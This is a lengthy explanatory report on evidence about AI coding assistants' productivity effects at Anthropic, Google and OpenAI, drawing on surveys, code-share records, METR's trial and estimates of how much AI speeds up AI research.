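Some jobs were too small to delegate, and one person rarely used Claude for anything likely to take less than ten minutes. Another said the biggest obstacle was that Claude lacked their knowledge of the team's code, and writing it all into a prompt could take longer than doing the job. People generally did high-level design themselves, as well as making the decisions that depended on knowing the organisation, and they reported the smallest gains in design and planning.

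Some respondents used Claude mainly to fill gaps in their knowledge, while others preferred to use it for familiar work, where they could spot mistakes. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", because only someone with experience would have seen the problem. The people who need the most help with a subject are therefore often the least able to check Claude's work on it.

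Several interviewees worried that relying on Claude would erode the skills they needed to supervise it, and some deliberately practised without it. AI users scored lower on a quiz in Shen and Tamkin's trial, which gives this worry some support. Other interviewees were happy to lose skills they no longer expected to need.

### Why some people spent longer

The survey asked about time and output separately. For almost every kind of task, staff reported spending a little less time on average and producing considerably more. But some people spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude.

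Some respondents who spent more time on tasks when using AI were cleaning up the code it produced. One said this happened "when I vibe code myself into a corner". Others needed extra time to understand code they had not written. But some took longer because they tested their work more thoroughly, explored unfamiliar code or kept working on problems they would once have abandoned, so the extra time was not always wasted.

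Anthropic also compared 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. On average, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a transcript rose from about 10 to 21, and the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of transcripts that involved building new features rose from 14% to 37%. These changes support the staff's account of handing over larger jobs, but they do not show whether staff finished those jobs sooner or did more of them in total.

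### What the questionnaire could measure

The precise averages came from fairly coarse answers. Staff who took Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* chose from bands such as 40–60% more done in the same time. The average therefore depends on the number that Anthropic assigned to each band, including the top one, which had no upper limit. Six of the eight possible answers described a gain, and only one covered losses, of any size.

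The survey's first question asked for the respondent's name, so staff were identifying themselves while telling their employer how well its main product worked. Anthropic acknowledges that this may have made their answers more positive. Respondents also gave the previous year's figures from memory, in the same questionnaire. Someone who felt that Claude had improved a great deal could easily have remembered it as less useful than it was, which would exaggerate the growth.

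About half of the responses came from people who answered a post in an internal chat channel. The rest came from direct messages to 207 people, of whom 31% replied. People with strong opinions about Claude, good or bad, may have been more likely to respond. Anthropic considers the 50% gain roughly consistent with a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer, although such counts also have weaknesses.

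### Anthropic's reply to METR's trial

Anthropic cites METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers down even though they believed it had made them faster. But Anthropic suggests that its own staff may have benefited from AI because they had learned which tasks to delegate. METR linked the slowdown to large, complex projects and to knowledge that developers had never written down, and Anthropic's staff said they tended not to give Claude that kind of work.

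This is a reasonable criticism of applying METR's result to Anthropic. METR randomly chose which tasks could involve AI, so its trial could not measure the benefit of using AI only on suitable ones. The developers in the trial also had no slowdown on the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

However, those developers kept choosing to use AI although it slowed them down on average, and choosing tasks well depends on the same judgment about when AI helps. Anthropic's staff may have had better judgment after more practice, but nobody timed them with and without Claude. A trial could test the explanation by letting people pick the tasks they would normally delegate, then having them do a random half of those tasks by hand.

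### Wide use and limited trust outside the labs

The programming site Stack Overflow received more than 49,000 responses to its 2025 developer survey. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), 79% of respondents already used AI tools, up from 44% two years earlier. But only 31% used agents at work (Stack Overflow, 2025), so many of the survey's answers about AI tools describe chatbots and autocomplete.

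More people distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it (33%), and only 3% trusted it highly. Stack Overflow (2025) reported that distrust had risen from 31% a year earlier. The company has also published slightly different figures for trust in 2025, including the 29% that ADTmag (2026) quotes, but distrust exceeds trust by a wide margin in every version.

The most common complaint was answers that were "almost right, but not quite", which 66% had encountered, while 45% said that debugging AI-written code took more time. Respondents could choose several complaints. The share who had encountered almost-right answers is probably higher among regular users, because 24% of respondents said they did not use AI regularly. If none of that 24% chose any other option, about 86% of regular users had encountered such answers. An almost-right answer can take more time to deal with than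 an obvious failure, because the programmer first has to find out what is wrong with it.

Responses also varied by type of work. About 19,200 people had no plans to use AI for deployment and monitoring (putting software into live use and watching how it runs), compared with about 5,000 for searching for answers. The first figure is 76% of the roughly 25,300 people who ruled out AI for at least one task, though Stack Overflow reports it as 76% of developers. The share of everyone surveyed must be lower.

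In its summary, Stack Overflow reports that 52% of developers found AI had a positive effect on their productivity, but it had asked them only whether AI had changed how they completed their work. Of those who answered a separate, more useful question about agents, 69% agreed that agents had made them more productive, 38% that agents had improved their code quality, and 17% that agents had improved team collaboration.

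Trust depends on more than how accurate the tools are. In India 56% of respondents trusted them, compared with 22% in Germany, although developers in both countries could use much the same products. Stack Overflow has an interest in the result, because people who ask a chatbot have less reason to visit its site. Its chief executive used the findings to promote the company as a source of trusted human knowledge.

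Stack Overflow (2026) reported that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31%, but the two figures are not comparable because the new answers let people say when they trusted it. The most common answer, chosen by 48%, was that they trusted AI when they could easily verify the output. Only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) adds that 67% of those developing with AI used it to write code in familiar areas, and 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Anthropic's staff had distinguished between tasks in a similar way a year earlier.

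### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked separately about gains in speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) and in value (how much more useful work a person produces).

Suppose someone spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on their usual work without AI, and the other four using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours, 3.9 times as long. But if the website is only a minor convenience, AI has hardly changed the value of the week's work.

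METR asked people about the value of their work with AI in three ways: how many months they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI the team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. The median gains in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median speed gain was 3 times. METR had expected the months and fraction questions to give matching results, since keeping half of the value without AI should correspond to a twofold gain with it. The results differed noticeably, so people's answers depended partly on the wording.

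Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent estimated a value gain of 1.3 times. Developers in METR's trial had expected a similar gain in speed from the tools of the time, forecasting that AI would cut their time by 24%, or make them 1.32 times as fast. The trial measured a slowdown, so the agreement between the two estimates is better evidence of what people believed than of what AI did for them. Survey respondents put the value gain at 2 times for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

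METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that this was better described as more output than as tenfold value.

METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group. Knowing about the trial may have made their estimates more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect. Their work may also have suited AI less. METR leans towards the first explanation, but the survey cannot rule out the others.

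The sample was far from representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of all participants regularly used Claude Code. The median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which is consistent with a large perceived benefit. METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied widely and Claude had estimated the salaries.

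### Later polls at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff reported much larger productivity gains with newer models. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic found the general picture plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. The question covered the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should have kept extra, less valuable work from inflating the estimates.

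When the fourfold figure first appeared, in the model's system card (a document describing its abilities and risks), it was unclear what staff had estimated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* noted that Anthropic had not published the question and that "productivity uplift" could mean several things, such as how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.

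Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a stricter comparison. It asked how much faster staff would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to do equally well without AI. Its best guess, made with low confidence, was about 1.55 times. This was an outsider's estimate rather than a measurement, so it shouldn't be set against the staff's answers, but it shows how much a different definition could change the result.

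In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff claimed several times that it had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller or different from what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it concentrated on the positive claims, so it might have missed contributions that people had underrated.

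Anthropic has also used staff surveys to argue that its models could not yet automate research. In a survey about Mythos Preview, one of 18 participants thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements to its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the participants, as they had for the previous model. But people may feel pressure to change their answers when they discuss them with their employer, and the company has reason to prefer low estimates when it uses a survey to reassure the public about risk.

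In May 2026, METR criticised a staff survey that Anthropic's February risk report had used to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had few participants, coarse answer options and problems with its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

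## Company records of AI use in frontier labs' development work

In 2024 and 2025, several frontier labs published counts of how much of their own code AI wrote. By late 2025 Google put the share at nearly half, and Anthropic's staff were each merging about two and a half times as many lines of code as in 2024. These figures come from records rather than opinions, but they depend heavily on what the company counts. For the same month, Google's engineers reported that AI had written either 29% or 71% of their code, depending on whether the total included pasted text.

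### Anthropic's merged code

Before Claude Code's preview launched in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged. By May 2026, Anthropic could attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines it merged into production. The remaining lines include work by Claude that Anthropic's tracing missed and code that ordinary software generated, so people typed only some of them.

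Code merged per person at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. Kwa (2026), of METR, estimates from Anthropic's chart that it reached 2.5 times the earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Most of the widely quoted eightfold rise therefore came after 2025.

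Anthropic gives two baselines for that eightfold rise, comparing the 2026 figure with 2021–2025 in one place and with 2024 alone in another. Output was flat until 2025, so adding 2021–2023 to the 2024 baseline would hardly change it, but adding 2025 would. If every quarter of 2025 had matched the fourth, the 2021–2025 average would be about 1.3 times the 2024 level. Eight times that average would be more than ten times the 2024 level, so the two descriptions cannot both be exact.

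If engineers merged eight times as much code as before and Claude wrote exactly 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything they used to merge. Engineers are unlikely to have been typing more by hand than before, so Claude's true share was probably higher than 80%, or other software generated much of the rest.

Anthropic's other main measure is merged pull requests, which rose by 67% per engineer per day when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so the figure includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. If it covers roughly the same people and period as the 2.5-fold rise in lines of code, the average pull request grew by about half (2.5 / 1.67 ≈ 1.5). That could mean more ambitious changes or just longer code.

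Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* repeats the 67% figure and adds that teams wrote 70–90% of their code "with Claude Code assistance". Assistance is a looser standard than authorship, since it can include a function that an engineer wrote with some help. The page calls pull requests an incomplete measure of speed but a close proxy for what engineering teams care about. It also introduces a feature that lets customers track the same counts, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to present them favourably.

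### Longer runs and harder tasks

Anthropic's usage records show people handing Claude larger pieces of work. Claude's longest run of actions without human input grew from about 10 to 21 between February and August 2025. A typical run was shorter, although Anthropic sometimes describes this figure as the number of actions Claude completes before it needs a person.

Part of the increase may reflect harder tasks. The average difficulty of transcripts rose from 3.2 (comparable to tracking down a Python import error) to 3.8 (comparable to building a caching system) on Anthropic's five-point scale. Design and planning appeared in 1% of transcripts in February and 10% in August. Anthropic drew its samples in proportion to use in each period, so it can compare the mix of tasks but not the total amount of work.

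The August records also show that teams used Claude Code quite differently. New features accounted for 55% of use on the team that does Claude's initial training, and much of that was running extra experiments. Understanding code accounted for 49% of the security team's use. Non-technical staff mostly used the tool for troubleshooting, such as fixing network problems. A company-wide average of lines of code or pull requests hides these differences. For the training team, a short script that runs a useful experiment may matter more than a large merged change.

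Claude Code still often failed at open-ended problems in late 2025. Anthropic reports that it succeeded at 76% of such tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, which implies a success rate of about 26% in November 2025. Another Claude model judged the sessions and counted a success only if Claude Code had clearly done the job without needing correction. Engineers could still have got something useful from many of the other sessions, but they had to step in.

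### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

By September, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" at Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams but not uniformly, though news articles reported the stronger claim.

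Ryan Greenblatt checked that month whether AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code, using public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Greenblatt concluded that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines of code on a minority of teams, but closer to 50% across the company. This was an informed estimate, because Anthropic had not published a measured share.

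AI's share of the code could be much closer to 90% if the count included any code that was at all useful, such as a script that someone runs once and deletes. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines, half of them written by AI, and runs another 4,000 lines of one-off scripts written entirely by AI. AI has then written 50% of the merged code and 90% of all the code. Greenblatt argues that people who hear "90% of the code" usually think of merged code.

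Greenblatt excluded from his count programs that models write as part of their own training, because no employee would otherwise have written them. But he would have counted a web page for viewing experiment results even if nobody would have bothered to build it by hand. By that standard, AI's share of code can rise without AI taking over any work that people used to do.

Greenblatt judged the forecast only for Anthropic, which was generous, since Amodei had not limited it to one company. Greenblatt then expected AI to be writing 90% of merged code 9 to 15 months after the original prediction. Fourteen months after it, Anthropic's measured figure was "more than 80%". Its leaders were still publicly estimating 90% or more, but Anthropic says that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. The forecast, by the usual meaning of its words, therefore missed its original schedule, though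 by months rather than many years.

### Google's percentages

Google has published figures for longer than Anthropic, but its figures are harder to compare. Some come from the engineers who build its internal tools, in *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*, *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) and *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026). Others come from what the chief executive, Pichai (2024), and the finance chief, in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), told investors. The table adds a figure from an April 2025 call, summarised by the investor site Alpha Spread, and a later one from The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

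| Date | AI's share | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.6% | Code added by single-line autocomplete | Google |
| June 2024 | 50% | Characters from accepted suggestions, as a share of those plus typed characters | Chandra and Tabachnyk |
| October 2024 | Over 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers then reviewed and accepted | Pichai |
| March 2025 | 28.7% | As in June 2024, but with most pasted text added to the total | Tabachnyk and colleagues |
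| March 2025 | 70.6% | The same month without pasted text | Tabachnyk and colleagues |
| April 2025 | Over 30% | Code added to the repository with AI assistance | Alpha Spread |
| October 2025 | Nearly 50% | "All code", with no further definition | Alphabet |
| 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated and developers then reviewed | The Decoder |

AI use almost certainly did not halve in the summer of 2024, although the table seems to show that it did. The June figure left out pasted text, and Pichai's October figure probably included it or measured something else.

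Together, the two figures for March 2025 imply that out of every 100 characters engineers added, about 29 came from AI suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. AI wrote most of the text that wasn't pasted but less than a third of the total, so its share depends heavily on whether pasted text is counted. Neither way of counting is obviously right. Moving existing code from one file to another isn't really writing, but it would be odd to ignore it completely, and the figures don't show where the pasted text came from.

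These counts also include code from accepted suggestions even if the engineer later rewrites it, so the 28.7% is not the share of finished software that AI wrote.

A better interface can raise the share of code written by AI without a better model. Google's autocomplete used to discard a suggestion when the programmer typed another letter, even if that letter matched the suggestion. Tabachnyk and colleagues changed it to keep suggestions that still matched. Programmers saw more suggestions and accepted them more often, and the share rose by 41% relative to its earlier level. In a separate two-week randomized experiment, giving the model more of the surrounding code raised the share by 11%, although suggestions took longer to appear.

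### What Google found about speed

Pichai has called speed the more important measure. In June 2025, he said that around 30% of code used AI suggestions and that Google estimated the resulting gain in engineering velocity at 10% (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). He said Google tried to measure velocity rigorously but found it hard, and he gave no formula. In 2022, when AI wrote about 3% of the code, Google reported that its autocomplete shortened coding iterations by 6%. The two gains measure different things, but the reported gain did not grow in proportion to AI's share of the code.

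In a later Google study, Tabachnyk and colleagues examined Transform Code, a feature that edits code in response to a short request in plain English. They compared about 36,000 developers who started using it during 2024 with 18,000 who did not, adjusting for role, seniority, programming language and other differences. Users submitted 17.5% more reviewed changes a month (95% confidence interval: 15.9% to 19.0%), and their searches for information outside the code editor were 3.6% shorter.

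The interval is narrow because there were many developers. As in the GitHub data, people may have tried the tool because they were busy. The two groups followed similar trends beforehand, but the gain was largest in the first two months and then shrank, much as it did with Docker. Tabachnyk and colleagues suggest that novelty may explain this pattern.

Active coding time per change, adjusted for the size of the change, did not clearly fall. If people submitted more changes and spent as long as before on each, they must have spent more time coding overall. The feature may have freed up time they had been spending elsewhere, or they may have had more time to code in those months anyway. Either way, the result is weaker evidence of faster coding than the 17.5% figure might seem.

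### OpenAI's use of Codex

In its October 2025 product announcement making Codex generally available, OpenAI said that nearly all of its engineers used the agent, up from just over half in July, and that they merged 70% more pull requests each week. It also said that Codex reviewed almost every pull request. OpenAI did not explain how it had calculated the 70%. The figure is close to Anthropic's 67%, but both companies were counting their own work in similar ways, so the two figures could share the same biases.

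OpenAI develops its Codex command-line tool in a public repository, so outsiders can examine part of its work. Epoch AI analysed merged pull requests there from 41 core contributors. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each one, and used the middle estimate. It then looked for days on which a contributor had produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure.

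Such days made up 2% of the total in the second quarter of 2025 (only two days out of 101), 0.7% in the third quarter, 1.0% in the fourth, and 8% in the second quarter of 2026. The increase came entirely in 2026. These records therefore give little sign that OpenAI's engineers were producing more per day as 2025 went on, even as more of the company took up Codex.

The estimates are rough. For the median pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also had to infer working days from commit dates, so a person who worked for three days and committed everything on the last would appear to have worked for only one. Like METR in its transcript study, Epoch AI treats the results as an upper limit on the time saved.

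### AlphaEvolve

A small amount of AI-written code can also be worth a great deal. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, a system that uses Gemini models to improve programs whose quality a computer can measure. It works in a loop:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scorer, which is code that runs any version of the program and grades it.
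2. The system picks some of the best earlier versions and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt.
3. Gemini proposes changes. A faster, cheaper model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The scorer runs each new program. A version that crashes or gives wrong answers drops out.
5. The system saves the promising versions, keeping some variety so that it does not get stuck on one approach, and uses them to seed the next round.

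Google used AlphaEvolve on the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while it still has spare processor capacity, which then goes unused. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for placing jobs that left fewer machines in this state. According to Google DeepMind, the formula had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

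AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, a calculation central to training Gemini. This made the code for the calculation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the code had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. Still, 1% of a frontier model's training is a lot of computing, and Google DeepMind reported that the system cut the engineering time for such work from weeks to days.

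Google reported these savings itself, but they measure something the company wanted, unlike a count of lines of code. However, as in Anthropic's test of training code, people had set the goal and the scoring method in advance, and much ordinary programming has no such method.

### Why a large share can bring a small gain

If AI writes 90% of the code, engineers are producing ten times as much only if they still write as much by hand as before and every extra line is equally useful. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really did write 90% of the code at Anthropic, engineers would be less than twice as productive.

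One reason, as with the Copilot trials, is that writing code is only part of the job. Engineers also have to supervise the AI. Suppose an engineer spends two hours of an eight-hour day writing code. An agent does 90% of that coding, saving 108 minutes, but the engineer spends 45 minutes writing instructions and checking the results. The net saving is 63 minutes, so the same work takes just under seven hours and output rises by about 15%.

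AI can also use more lines of code to do the same thing. Kwa looked at ten developers from METR's first trial who had done tasks both with and without AI. When they could use AI, they added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines, and Kwa's rough central figure is 1.83. If that figure applied to Anthropic in late 2025, adjusting for it would reduce the 2.5-fold rise in lines to about 1.4-fold.

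Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the later growth, because AI was already writing most of the code by the end of 2025 and newer Claude models did not seem much wordier. This argument is reasonable for 2026 but weaker for 2025, when Claude took over writing much of Anthropic's code from people and a change in style would have had its largest effect.

Some of the new code also has little value. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to diagram all of a project's dependencies and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Nobody would have done either by hand. People may write more of this code partly because working with an agent is fun.

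However, work that nobody would have done by hand is sometimes valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so it didn't save four years of wages, but its customers got a more reliable service.

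Anthropic has also run into the bottleneck in human review that the GitHub data suggested, and it now has Claude check every proposed change before anyone merges it. This would make human reviewers' work easier, but the company estimated from tests on past changes that the tool would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

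## Estimates of how far assistants sped up AI research itself

The research speed-up, the factor by which AI raises the pace of a lab's overall progress, is usually much smaller than the uplift, the factor by which AI raises one person's useful output. Doubling the speed at which engineers write code does not double the speed at which a lab improves its models, because researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret the results, and the experiments need computing power.

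Nobody measured the research speed-up directly in 2024 or 2025. Most estimates from researchers, forecasters and one chief executive put it at a factor of about 1.05 to 1.3. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up.

### What faster coding is worth

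Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on coding and 20 on everything else, and an assistant makes the coding twice as fast. The same week's work now takes 10 + 20 = 30 hours, so the researcher works 40/30 ≈ 1.33 times as fast. In general, if coding takes a share s of the time and becomes g times as fast,

uplift = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

With s at one half, even instant coding could not raise the uplift above 2.

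This calculation assumes that the new code is as useful as the old, that the doubled speed already allows for time spent checking it, that AI doesn't help with anything else, and that the researcher keeps the same mix of work. But people may write more code when it takes less time, for instance to run an extra experiment instead of thinking longer about which one to run. Kwa models this choice with the CES formula, which the GitHub study also used. The table applies it to the same researcher, who now works a full 40 hours and divides the time as productively as possible.

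| How easily code replaces other work | Hours spent coding | Uplift | Progress if computing power is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (elasticity 0) | 13 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 20 | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| Easily (elasticity 2) | 27 | 1.50 | 1.22 |

If the researcher spends the saved hours on code that nobody needs, the uplift could be lower than any of these.

The last column allows for computing power. A researcher with a new training method has to try it out, and the lab has only so many chips for experiments. If progress depends equally on labour and computing power, a simple formula is

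progress = √(labour × computing power)

With computing power fixed, an uplift of 1.33 speeds up progress by √1.33, or about 1.15. This gives labour and computing power equal weight, which is a guess. Greenblatt has used 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, which gives 1.17. If every experiment were already waiting for chips, faster coding might add nothing. If the lab bought a third more computing power at the same time, progress would be 1.33 times as fast, but only part of that speedup would be due to the assistant.

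Even this covers only progress in methods, and models also improve because labs train them with more computing power. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, which implies that better methods account for half to two thirds of it. At those shares, doubling the researcher's coding speed would make the lab's models improve only 8–10% faster.

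Anthropic's staff reported an average productivity gain of 50% in August 2025. By the same calculation, a gain of that size would speed up methods by 22% and overall progress by 11–15%. If the staff overestimated their gains, as the developers in METR's trial did, the true speedup would be smaller.

### Estimates from the period

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked a few researchers how much AI assistance was speeding up progress on algorithms at their companies. It summarised the answers of four researchers at frontier labs, mostly from November 2024, as a speedup of about 1.1 to 1.2 times. A fuller list, with answers up to March 2025 and one from a former lab researcher, included estimates of 1.05–1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2 times.

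The group thought even these answers were probably too high, because people tend to forget how much progress depends on computing power. At least two respondents seemed to confuse faster work with faster progress. The criticism is reasonable, but it means the estimate is based largely on the forecasters' own judgment.

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. It predicted that the agents of mid-2025 would take instructions much like employees and sometimes save hours of work, but would be unreliable in practice. It put the research speed-up at 1.05 in December 2024, 1.13 in April 2025, 1.21 in August and 1.30 in December. A figure of 1.30 means a week of research with AI would have taken 1.3 weeks without it. These figures are not quite comparable with the survey's, because the scenario's baseline allowed AI models from up to 2023, while the survey's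 stopped at 2022.

Some readers thought the scenario far too cautious. One argued in 2025 that the true speed-up was already near 2, partly because METR's time horizons had begun to double about every four months instead of every seven. The forecasters thought the main cause of the faster doubling was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the reader came to agree that this explained it better than AI speeding up research did.

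In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its 2025 predictions and found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. That grade combines several measures, so it doesn't show how accurate the 1.30 figure was.

The group later estimated that AI at the start of 2026 was worth having 1.6 times as many software engineers, then corrected this median to 1.8. This is a parallel uplift, which compares AI with extra people, and not a research speed-up. A serial uplift compares AI with the same people working faster. Working faster is worth more than enlarging the team by the same factor, because a larger team has to coordinate and some work cannot be split. In the group's model, the serial uplift is the square root of the parallel one, so 1.8 times as many engineers would be worth only about 1.34 times the speed, and only on coding.

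Greenblatt guessed that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, gave a serial uplift of around 1.3 across all of the staff's work. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a lower figure for the whole company. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026 that coding models gave "maybe" a 15–20% total speed-up, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

| Estimate | Date it describes | What it measures | Factor |
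|---|---|---|---|
| Lab researchers' survey | Late 2024 | Progress on algorithms | 1.1–1.2 |
| *AI 2027* | December 2025 | Progress on algorithms | 1.30 |
| Amodei | August 2025 | Total speed-up | 1.05 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Total speed-up | 1.15–1.20 |
| Greenblatt | Claude Opus 4.5 | Serial uplift on all work | 1.3 |
| AI Futures Project | Start of 2026 | Parallel uplift on coding | 1.8 (first given as 1.6) |

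Greenblatt's figure and Amodei's are closer than they look, because with Greenblatt's weights, a serial uplift of 1.3 would speed up methods by a factor of about 1.16. Their agreement is still weak evidence, since these are informed guesses by a few people who read one another's work, and none of them had a comparison group.

### Does eight times as much code mean more than twice the research?

In July 2026 Kwa tried to calculate uplift from records instead. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code each as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the elasticity is 1, the uplift is the square root of the rise in code:

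uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The elasticity of substitution between coding and other AI research work is unknown, but it barely affects the estimated uplift when code output rises eightfold. If the elasticity were 2, code would easily replace other work and researchers would spend most of their time coding, so they could produce eight times as much code by coding only 4.8 times as fast. If it were 0.5, they would spend less time coding and would have to code about 23 times as fast. The differences in coding time and speed nearly cancel, so the uplift is 2.91 in the first case and 2.75 in the second.

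The result depends more on whether a line of code is still worth as much. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, such as a quick script, and less with code where a mistake would ruin a large experiment. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the range falls to 1.84–2.08. However, the model leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made that half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate of 2.83 would rise to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

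Nate Rush, who co-led METR's randomized trial, agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one measure. If the code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.7 times as much useful code, and the formula gives an uplift of about 1.6.

Other critics questioned the assumption that people divide their time to maximize research progress. Much of the new code may go into products such as Claude Code, which bring in money but do not directly improve the next model. Staff may also merge more code because the company tracks and publishes how much they merge. Kwa accepts that convenience and fun affect what people work on, but thinks these problems are unlikely to bring the uplift below 2.

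That figure is plausible for mid-2026 but should not be applied to 2025. In the last quarter of 2025 the rise was only 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of about 1.58 by the same formula. The elasticity matters more at this level, with results ranging from 1.45 (elasticity 2) to 1.72 (elasticity 0.5). Dividing the rise by 1.83 to correct for wordiness lowers the central estimate to about 1.17. With Greenblatt's weights, uplifts of 1.17 and 1.58 would make methods improve 1.09 and 1.29 times as fast, which is close to the range of guesses in the table.

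### How a large uplift can change little

Some people doubt that individual gains add up to faster progress. A research team might have time to write the code for 10 experiments a week, enough chips to run 12, and time to interpret 15. An assistant that makes coding four times as fast would let the team write code for 40 experiments, but the team could still run only 12. Its progress would rise by 20%, even if every programmer truthfully reported a fourfold gain.

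People may also report a gain too soon. They tend to judge a new model by how quickly it does the tasks that used to fill their week, before they have run into the next bottleneck.

However, a lab would probably not leave 28 finished experiments waiting. It could buy more chips, move programmers to interpreting results, or have the assistant rewrite the experiments to use less computing power. These changes take time, so the gain may be small at first and grow later.

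In April 2026, Anthropic believed that individual gains were translating into much smaller gains in overall progress. Its staff reported a median fourfold uplift with Claude Mythos Preview, but the company described its overall acceleration as "well short of" an AI-caused doubling. It estimated that a doubling would require roughly ten times as much uplift, or about fortyfold.

Outside estimates of the serial uplift needed to double overall progress are far lower. Greenblatt put it at about 5, and Kwa, using Greenblatt's weights, gets 3.5. The AI Futures Project's model gives about 8. Cotra assumes that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast, and squares that to allow for fixed computing power, which gives 4 to 9.

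Part of the gap may come from differing definitions. Greenblatt doubts that Anthropic's 40 can be a serial uplift. If staff meant something closer to extra people, and the square-root rule held for all their work, 40 would correspond to a serial uplift of about 6, which is close to the outside estimates. The fourfold gain would then be only a twofold serial uplift. Anthropic has not explained its method in enough detail to check this. Under any of these models, though, the uplifts reported in 2025 were too small to double a lab's progress.

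### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

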